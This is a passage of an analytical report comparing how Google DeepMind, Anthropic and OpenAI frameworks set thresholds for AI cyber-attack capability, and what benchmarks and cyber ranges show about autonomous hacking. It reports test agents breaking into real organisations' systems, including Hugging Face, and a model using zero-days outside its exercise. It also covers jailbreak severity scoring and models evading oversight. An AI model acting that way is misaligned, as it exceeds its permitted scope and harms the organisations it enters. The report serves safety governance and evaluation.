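In version 3.0, Google replaced the tenfold reduction with expected harm, which is closer to what people care about. Making an attack ten times cheaper adds little harm if hardly anyone wants to carry it out, while halving the cost of a popular one might add a lot. But outsiders could have used measurements of time and money to argue about a tenfold reduction. To estimate expected harm, Google has to guess how many people will attack, what they will target and how well defenders will adapt. It has not published a figure for "severe" harm, and "sufficient" uplift is whatever produces that much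 harm. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### Where the autonomy level went

Google has not explained why it removed the cyber autonomy level. Version 3.0 lists the earlier versions without describing what changed, and the change log in version 3.1 covers only that version. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, comes closest to giving a reason. It says Google "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation, but it does not mention cyber autonomy.

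Google may have treated autonomy as a form of uplift. Version 2.0 had already defined both levels in terms of cost, which made them hard to tell apart except by their targets. The expected-harm test counts automated attacks without needing a separate level for them. Google's method of assessment is also consistent with this. According to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, its cyber risk modelling considers how far the model, once built into a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. A system can reduce that cost either by doing the work itself or by advising a person.

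Another possible explanation, though an unlikely one, is that Google left autonomy to the parts of the framework about machine learning research and misalignment. Flynn and colleagues give it some support by associating the research levels with a model's "potential for undirected action". But a model reaches those levels by substantially accelerating AI progress or by replacing a team of Google's AI researchers, and it could be very good at breaking into companies without doing either. The misalignment levels are an unlikely replacement because version 2.0 already contained them alongside the cyber autonomy level. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level, called its misalignment levels "illustrative only", and attached no conditions for accepting risk to them.

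This second interpretation also confuses two meanings of autonomy, carrying out an attack without help and attacking without being asked. Google DeepMind always classed the cyber autonomy level as misuse, in which a person starts the attack and the model carries it out. It also described version 1.0's separate Autonomy domain as misuse, although that domain covered models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google DeepMind had dropped the domain by version 2.0. The cyber autonomy level never covered models that attack without being asked, so Google DeepMind did not move that case elsewhere when it removed the level.

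Absorption is the better explanation, but only a partial one, because the old autonomy level covered organisations with limited security, while the uplift level covers high-impact attacks. Google may have decided that break-ins at poorly defended organisations were not severe enough for a CCL. That would fit its stated aim of focusing on the most critical threats, and Google had acknowledged since 2024 that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks. The Hindustan Times article describes a framework that may show what now falls outside the threshold. The framework, called exploit_agent, finds and exploits flaws without a person in the loop, and researchers linked it to activity against French media, entertainment and education websites. A model that could do this reliably could plausibly have met the 2024 autonomy level. Under the current wording, Google would first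 have to decide whether the attacks were high-impact and how much harm they caused in total.

A cyberattack that a model launches without being asked falls mainly under a level that Google DeepMind calls Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Hacking skill would help a model do this, but the definition doesn't require it.

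The split affects Google's own use of its models. At the cyber CCL, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development, although it still has to protect the weights. If a model reaches the stealth level, Google also has to consider high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards against a misaligned model as soon as a model at cyber High is used internally at large scale.

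### Tracked levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind introduced two Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1, one for stealth and one for CBRN weapons. These mark the point where a model could do significant but less than severe harm, and they require a proportionate version of the same risk assessment. Google created none for cyber, though it says it may add more levels.

The old autonomy level would have been an obvious fit for a cyber tracked level, since automated break-ins at small organisations could easily do significant harm without the total harm being severe. Google deems a model below the cyber CCL to pose an acceptable cyber risk, though it may apply some safeguards earlier. A new tracked level would still need a clearer boundary between significant and severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by a member of the research organisation GovAI,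 welcomes the tracked levels but points out that Google doesn't explain how the two differ in practice.

Cyber has an alert threshold, which warns that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. Reaching it doesn't imply that the model can already do a particular amount of harm. The procedure began in version 1.0, when Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with model size, data and algorithmic improvements) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted tests that a model would be sure to pass before it came within one such interval of a CCL.

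Google no longer specifies those intervals. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate the systems that others might build with it. The alert threshold may depend on test scores, expert judgement or other information, and Google sets it "marginally" below the CCL.

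When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the CCL, consults internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to the model card excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

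Google DeepMind has also weakened its commitment on what to do when safeguards aren't ready. In version 1.0, it said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL without adequate security. In version 2.0, it said only that a response plan "may involve" such a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention pausing development, but the company still can't release a model that has reached a CCL publicly until Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

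## How do Anthropic's frameworks treat cyber capability?

Anthropic publishes a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53 and other laws. Only the FCF covers cyberattacks. The RSP has thresholds for other dangers but none for cyber, even though Anthropic presents it as the company's own view of best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires.

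### Four thresholds, none for cyber

The current thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It appears to be the latest version, but Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July, so a newer one may exist.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Uplift |
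| Novel chemical or biological weapons | With the model, a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit a scarce, world-leading specialist | Uplift |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A heavily relied-on system with access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Autonomy, combined with access |
| Automated research and development | The model can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Either automation or acceleration |

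Anthropic gives a detailed uplift criterion for novel weapons. It describes the team, suggests that the specialists number in the hundreds, and sets the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

The other two thresholds address cyber capability only indirectly. Hacking skill could help a misaligned model commit sabotage, but a model reaches the sabotage threshold because people rely on it and give it access, and because it has some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The research threshold also covers weapons development, which might conceivably include cyberweapons, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research under it.

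The omission has practical consequences because several of Anthropic's duties depend on the table. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must analyse at least the threats in the table and discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Covering cyber is optional. Two other duties apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If a report covers such models and is heavily redacted, it must undergo outside review. Anthropic has also promised to delay development of such models, if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model that could break into almost any network but was mediocre at AI research would trigger neither duty, though Anthropic could still choose to pause for any reason.

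### Cyber operations in version 2

Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set thresholds for weapons and for AI research. It also listed "Cyber Operations", the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", as one further capability that Anthropic wanted to investigate before setting a threshold. Anthropic's examples were discovering chains of new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect.

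"Enhance" describes uplift and "automate" describes autonomy. Anthropic joined them with "or", so either was enough. The expert-steered model would have had the listed capability because it greatly enhances attacks, even though it falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. An agent that carried out sophisticated attacks overnight would also have had it.

Anthropic didn't specify an attacker or a baseline, or explain what it meant by "significantly". "Destructive" is also awkward, because an extensive, hard-to-detect intrusion sounds more like espionage than sabotage, and a spy who only copies files hasn't destroyed anything in the ordinary sense.

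These gaps mattered less than they would have in a real threshold, because having the capability triggered no automatic requirements. For weapons and AI research, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. For cyber, it promised only to consult experts, consider tiered access or phased release, and test models before or after deployment. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to release a model before running any cyber tests on it.

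Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a cyber threshold. It wasn't yet clear where the threshold should lie or what safeguards it should require, and stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. The second reason helps explain why Anthropic treated cyber differently from biological weapons, where it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". A software company can use a model that finds flaws to fix its own code before anyone attacks it, but instructions for making a pathogen are much less useful to a hospital.

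Anthropic said it would keep assessing the risk, aiming to set the thresholds in a future version of the policy, but it later removed the entry. The company's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention cyber, so it probably removed the entry in version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) called a comprehensive rewrite when it took effect on 24 February.

### Reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic doesn't explain the omission in version 3.4, but three of its general reasons for the policy's new form might apply to cyber.

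Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Earlier versions of its framework required fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now finds these too rigid for future models, and prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe. But this is a reason to be flexible about tests and safeguards, and it applies to every field in the table. Anthropic has kept its AI research threshold, even though it has revised it twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

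Anthropic also argues that one developer can't make the world safe by holding back while less careful competitors continue. This also doesn't explain why the table has no cyber row. The table separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow unilaterally, so Anthropic could have added a cyber row on the same terms.

The more plausible explanation is that Anthropic wants the RSP to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal duties to separate documents. It may believe that even very costly cyberattacks seldom reach that level. If so, the omission is odd, given that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses cyberattacks alongside three risks that do have thresholds in the RSP: biological weapons, loss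 of control and automated research. Anthropic also warns there that frontier models can already find critical software flaws on a large scale, which increases the risk to hospitals and the energy grid.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic announced the FCF shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The FCF covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic uses tiers to evaluate its models' capabilities for these risks. It has since added harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses under the FCF, which brings the list into line with the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice.

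In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues summarised the cyber tiers in one sentence, writing that Anthropic had noted that the novelty, persistence and extent of automation of an attack could be important additions to the criteria in its safety policy. The extent of automation is a measure of autonomy, and it suggests a scale rather than a requirement that no human intervene. Novelty resembles OpenAI's condition that a Critical model devise new strategies. Persistence, in security jargon, usually means keeping access to a system after breaking in. None of the three measures uplift, but Jackson and colleagues describe them as additions to the older wording, which included "enhance". The tiers therefore probably combine uplift and autonomy, although a one-sentence summary is weak evidence for this. Anthropic has since dropped the older wording from the RSP.

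Jackson and colleagues add that Anthropic did not explicitly link the tiers to thresholds. Unlike a threshold, a tier that only describes a model's capability does not oblige the developer to respond.

The FCF's legal role gives Anthropic's cyber assessments some protection. When Anthropic announced the FCF, it argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments as models improved or competition intensified. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, but the FCF still covered them. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that each of its members had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Of Anthropic's two frameworks, only the FCF now does this.

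METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a cyber tier could be more explicit, though it is a template for a hypothetical developer and not evidence of what Anthropic's tiers contain. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can autonomously carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR measures this by whether the model can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone using its advanced offensive abilities.

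METR's tier depends only on autonomy, so the expert-steered model could easily fall below it. METR notes that developers may want to add tiers for uplift. It does not present the template as a recommendation, and it warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

### An uplift test for jailbreaks

Anthropic has an explicit uplift test for cyber, but it applies the test to failures of its safeguards. In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The scale uses four factors to score jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

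| Factor | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a significant acceleration of experts' work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A technique that works widely |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | A model that does more of the work, for a user with less skill in using language models |
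| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public or easy to find |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic identifies capability gain as the uplift criterion. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets zero overall, however easily the model can turn it into an attack. Autonomy counts under ease of weaponisation, where the score rises as the model does more of the work. It can therefore only raise the score of a jailbreak that already provides uplift.

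The scale would capture much of what the expert-steered model offers, because a model that significantly accelerates experts can earn the highest score for capability gain. Anthropic would lower the score if the model produced many useless results and an expert had to pick out the good ones, reasoning that the attacker would still supply the judgment the model was supposed to replace.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. It illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have been severe. A jailbreak that did so today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw. In the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand's paraphrase, the test is whether a jailbreak goes beyond what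 is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

This is the moving baseline that Jackson and colleagues criticise in capability thresholds, where it can hide a growing danger. It is more reasonable for jailbreaks, because a company deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak needs to know how much uplift it provides today.

Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5 may do. It tries to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and is more willing to let it find flaws that they can. If competitors' models improve, fewer flaws will fall into the first group. Some restrictions, including the ban on automatically generating exploits, apply regardless of what other models can do.

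### Whether a fixed threshold would help

The best argument against a fixed cyber threshold is that defenders need these capabilities too. Anthropic points to the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A threshold that restricted access to a model as soon as it became good at finding flaws could leave software less secure. Anthropic also did not need a threshold to give Fable 5 stricter cyber filters than its earlier models, while accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

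But this is an argument about which safeguards a threshold should require. Anthropic already separates uses that mainly help attackers, such as ransomware, hidden control channels and sabotage of power or water systems, from ordinary defensive work. It places some uses, including exploit development, in a middle group that it would like to open to known, trustworthy users once it has better controls. A cyber threshold could require this kind of selective access.

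The worry about vague thresholds is also reasonable, since "significantly enhance" could mean almost anything. But Anthropic could base a cyber threshold on its threshold for novel biological weapons. A model might cross it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred people able to break into the hardest targets, with the AI of 2023 as the baseline. Applying this threshold would still take judgment, but it would specify the attacker and the baseline, and it would cover a model steered by an expert. If the threshold proved wrong, Anthropic could revise it, as it has revised its others. METR's template addresses outdated thresholds by requiring at least one tier beyond the developer's current models.

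Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the main point of the old safety levels, for outsiders, was to commit Anthropic to doing what it had promised even if that became expensive, or at least to admitting that it hadn't. Anthropic concedes that flexibility creates a problem, because developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but criticizes companies' frameworks in general, which it says "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

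Even an imprecise threshold can change what a company does before any model crosses it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When Anthropic decided how to release Claude Mythos Preview that spring, its voluntary policy contained no cyber threshold that could have the same effect.

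## What evidence shows that a model can attack autonomously?

Of the three developers, only OpenAI still has a cyber threshold that requires a model to act alone. Evidence of autonomy also matters for the other two developers' criteria. Unattended attacks can add to the expected harm that Google DeepMind estimates, and Anthropic's compliance tiers appear to depend partly on how much of an attack a model automates.

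To show that a model meets an autonomy criterion, a tester has to establish that the model carried out the whole attack, without human help after the start, against a target with realistic defences. If the criterion requires success against "many" targets, as OpenAI's zero-day condition does, the tester has to establish that too.

A model's performance on separate tasks is a poor guide to whether it can complete a whole attack, because failures compound. If an intrusion takes 32 steps and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete about 19% of its intrusions (0.95³²). If it succeeds 99% of the time, it will complete about 72%. An agent that can go back and retry a step will do better, but a model can still score very well on separate tasks and rarely finish an attack.

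OpenAI's two conditions for Critical require different evidence. To meet the zero-day condition, a model must find flaws itself in many critical systems and develop working exploits for them, but it doesn't have to break into a network and steal anything. The novel-attack condition requires a whole operation against hardened targets, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many targets.

| Kind of test | No help after the start | Whole attack | Realistic defences | Many targets |
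|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set | Yes | No, one skill at a time | No, the systems are deliberately flawed | Many, but small and artificial |
| Exploit-writing benchmark | Yes, but the tester supplies the flaw | No | Optional | Many flaws in real software |
| Current software with no planted flaw | Yes | Seldom | Some | Yes |
| Undefended cyber range | Yes | Yes, except for getting in | No | No |
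| Hardened cyber range | Yes | From inside the network to administrator control | Some, but no defenders | No |

### Capture-the-flag exercises and task length

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag exercises in April 2026. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI cautions that even the expert exercises test particular skills in isolation.

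In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI also uses a set of short, self-contained exercises to estimate how long a task a model can complete reliably. The length of each exercise is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed real experts on just over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole set and uses the success rates to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself may take more or less time.

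In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and in May AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

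By then, the measure no longer worked for the best models. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the length at which its success rate would fall to 80% is unknown. AISI gets usable figures only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which it admits understates what the models can do. It has also timed few human experts on the six longest exercises. The trend rests on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

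In spring 2026, Mythos Preview exceeded the eight-hour standard in METR's template on AISI's longest exercises. But these exercises have no network to cross and nobody to hide from, so a developer using METR's tier would still have to decide whether they represent damaging attacks.

### ExploitGym

Exploit-writing benchmarks are more realistic because they use flaws from real software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Google Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave them advice and access to models.

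For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The input may do no more than crash the program. The agent has to develop it into an exploit that runs code with privileges an attacker shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues hide a flag that only such code can reach. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and a second AI agent must judge from the record of the run that the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two judging models against human experts on 58 runs. One model agreed with the experts on all 58 runs and the other on 56.

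The judge makes scores easier to compare but excludes some of the best evidence of autonomy. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw. In the other 90 runs it used a flaw that nobody had pointed out to it, and Wang and colleagues count all 90 as failures. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. The software was old, so the agents may have known some of the unintended flaws from training, but a tester interested in OpenAI's zero-day condition should still examine those runs first.

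Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit. When they repeated the successful runs with the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But the two-hour limit understated Mythos Preview's ability, because its successes kept rising without levelling off when it was given six hours.

Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on ExploitGym of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models without a time limit, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the two-hour runs. For OpenAI's specialised security models, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's own scores may not all be comparable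 with each other. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, well above the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber, so either the newer model was worse at writing exploits or the test conditions had changed.

A score of 48.5% is strong evidence that GPT-6 Cyber can turn known flaws into working exploits by itself, but much weaker evidence that it can find flaws, which the zero-day condition also requires. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may not be exploitable.

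Another problem with old flaws is that a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI tried to avoid this with a second benchmark, ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on the standard version, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Memory of the older flaws may explain some of the drop, but OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow the kind of attack it was testing for. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the exercise.

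### Current software with no planted flaw

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, makes models search for flaws themselves. FrontierCyber, the main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, has 226 challenges on up-to-date commercial and open-source products. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that a tester can verify, but has no planted flaw or intended route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

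Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server, including on the latest release. It also took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would need a second exploit to escape. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

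OpenAI's research with GPT-6 Cyber provides the largest numbers. Its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity, and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.6 Sol had written exploits for 166 with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

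The 948 exploits are all in the Linux kernel, so they don't clearly meet OpenAI's condition, which requires exploits in many systems. A single kernel exploit could threaten many systems because an enormous number of machines run Linux, but OpenAI doesn't say whether to count programs or the machines that run them. Irregular's 86 solved challenges are better evidence of breadth, even though there are far fewer of them.

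### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, closely resembles the theft of the customer database. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires it to explore the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

In the set-up described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a simple agent reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. It has standard security tools and may use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the task-length measure.

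Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026 it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 in the first results, reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and 3 of 10 in the figures AISI published in May. By then a later version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10. OpenAI has since reported 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

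Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three completions are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so luck could account for some of the improvement between April and May. This imprecision matters less for an autonomy criterion, because one completion without help shows that the model can do it, and an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, it doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a plan over a long attack.

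A more serious limitation is that AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. The agent also started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

AISI had a second range at the time, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

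### A hardened range

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The results, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, are the strongest evidence so far from any simulated network that a model can attack autonomously.

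Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches each computer for attacks. AISI planted no route through it. The agent had no login details and a single objective, to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished The Last Ones 7 times in 10, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

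AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the network's defences, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. This is close to OpenAI's novel-attack condition, in which a model devises and carries out a new strategy when given only a goal.

This evidence still has gaps. A mistake in AISI's set-up let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, so the test again began with the attacker partly inside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching or responding to the alerts.

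Defenders might make a large difference to whether a model's attack succeeds. In Irregular's smaller tests, Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, the skill an attacker needs most when someone is watching. Evasion was also the one skill that barely improved, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, saying that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh nevertheless thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, because many of those networks are less secure than the simulated one.

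### What counts as human intervention

OpenAI does not define "without human intervention". If the phrase covered everything a person does, no model could meet the condition, because someone has to build and start the agent. A tester therefore has to decide which human work counts as intervention, and the most sensible choice depends on why autonomy is dangerous. An autonomous attacker is dangerous largely because one person can run a thousand copies of it. Human work limits the attacks only when someone has to repeat it for each target, rather than do it once for all thousand copies.

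On this test, choosing the target usually doesn't count as intervention, because naming a company takes seconds and a thief could give the agent a list. OpenAI's novel-attack condition also allows for it, since the model receives a goal. But a researcher who picks out the file that probably contains a flaw has done part of the search. ExploitGym gives the model even more help by supplying the flaw and an input that triggers it. By contrast, Rob T. Lee of Dragos, an industrial security company, said that his company put an OpenAI model on a simulated power plant network and "told it almost nothing". The model found two zero-days in the plant's engineering software.

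*Building the tools* is one-off work too, and OpenAI's zero-day condition explicitly allows the model to have tools. But if the tools contain the strategy, engineers have devised much of the attack themselves. For example, they might write a program that has the model scan the network, then try a list of known passwords, then look for a database. That would undermine a claim about novel strategies, though it might not matter for zero-days. AISI's test in The Last Ones avoids this problem because its agent is simple.

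*Filtering the results* requires a person only when software can't do it. Software can check whether a flag is correct or an exploit runs, even across a million attempts. But if a model reports 1,000 suspicious passages of code and an expert has to pick out the ten real flaws, the expert supplies the scarcest skill in the process, and has to do so every time. Anthropic reasons the same way when it lowers the severity it assigns to a jailbreak whose output an expert has to sort.

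Restarting failed runs is the hardest case. If a model completes an attack in 30% of its runs, the probability of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. When a program restarts the agent automatically, the extra runs cost the attacker money but involve no human intervention. If a person reads the record of a failed run and restarts the agent just before its mistake, that person is steering it. Automatic restarts can also make a test less realistic, because a tester can reset a simulated network after each failure, while a real company may notice the first attempt and change its passwords before the second.

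Published results seldom give enough detail to apply these distinctions. OpenAI says that "expert-led assessments" showed Astra could use unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers, whereas Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two may have meant different things by "hardened". "Expert-led" is also ambiguous. It could mean that experts designed and judged the tests or that they guided the model through the attacks, and only the first would be evidence of autonomy. The same doubt applies to the Firefox flaws, which OpenAI's researchers found with the model's help. A developer could resolve it by publishing a log of every human action during a run, along with what the person knew about the target at the time.

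### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents undergoing cyber evaluations got into computer systems belonging to real organisations, including Hugging Face. Nobody had built or weakened these systems for a test. Testers ordinarily choose the targets, but these agents chose their own and got past whatever defences the organisations had. One such case is better evidence that a model can attack a real organisation without human direction than many completed cyber ranges.

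The incidents are much less useful than ranges for measuring a model's capability. A range test records failures as well as successes, and a tester can repeat it with another model. After an accidental intrusion, it is hard to know how many other systems the agents tried and failed to enter, or whether the ones they entered were hardened. A few victims also don't amount to "many". Attacks by criminals and spies provide even less evidence of autonomy, because outsiders rarely know whether a person or the model carried out each step. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, but that label would fit either version of the customer database theft.

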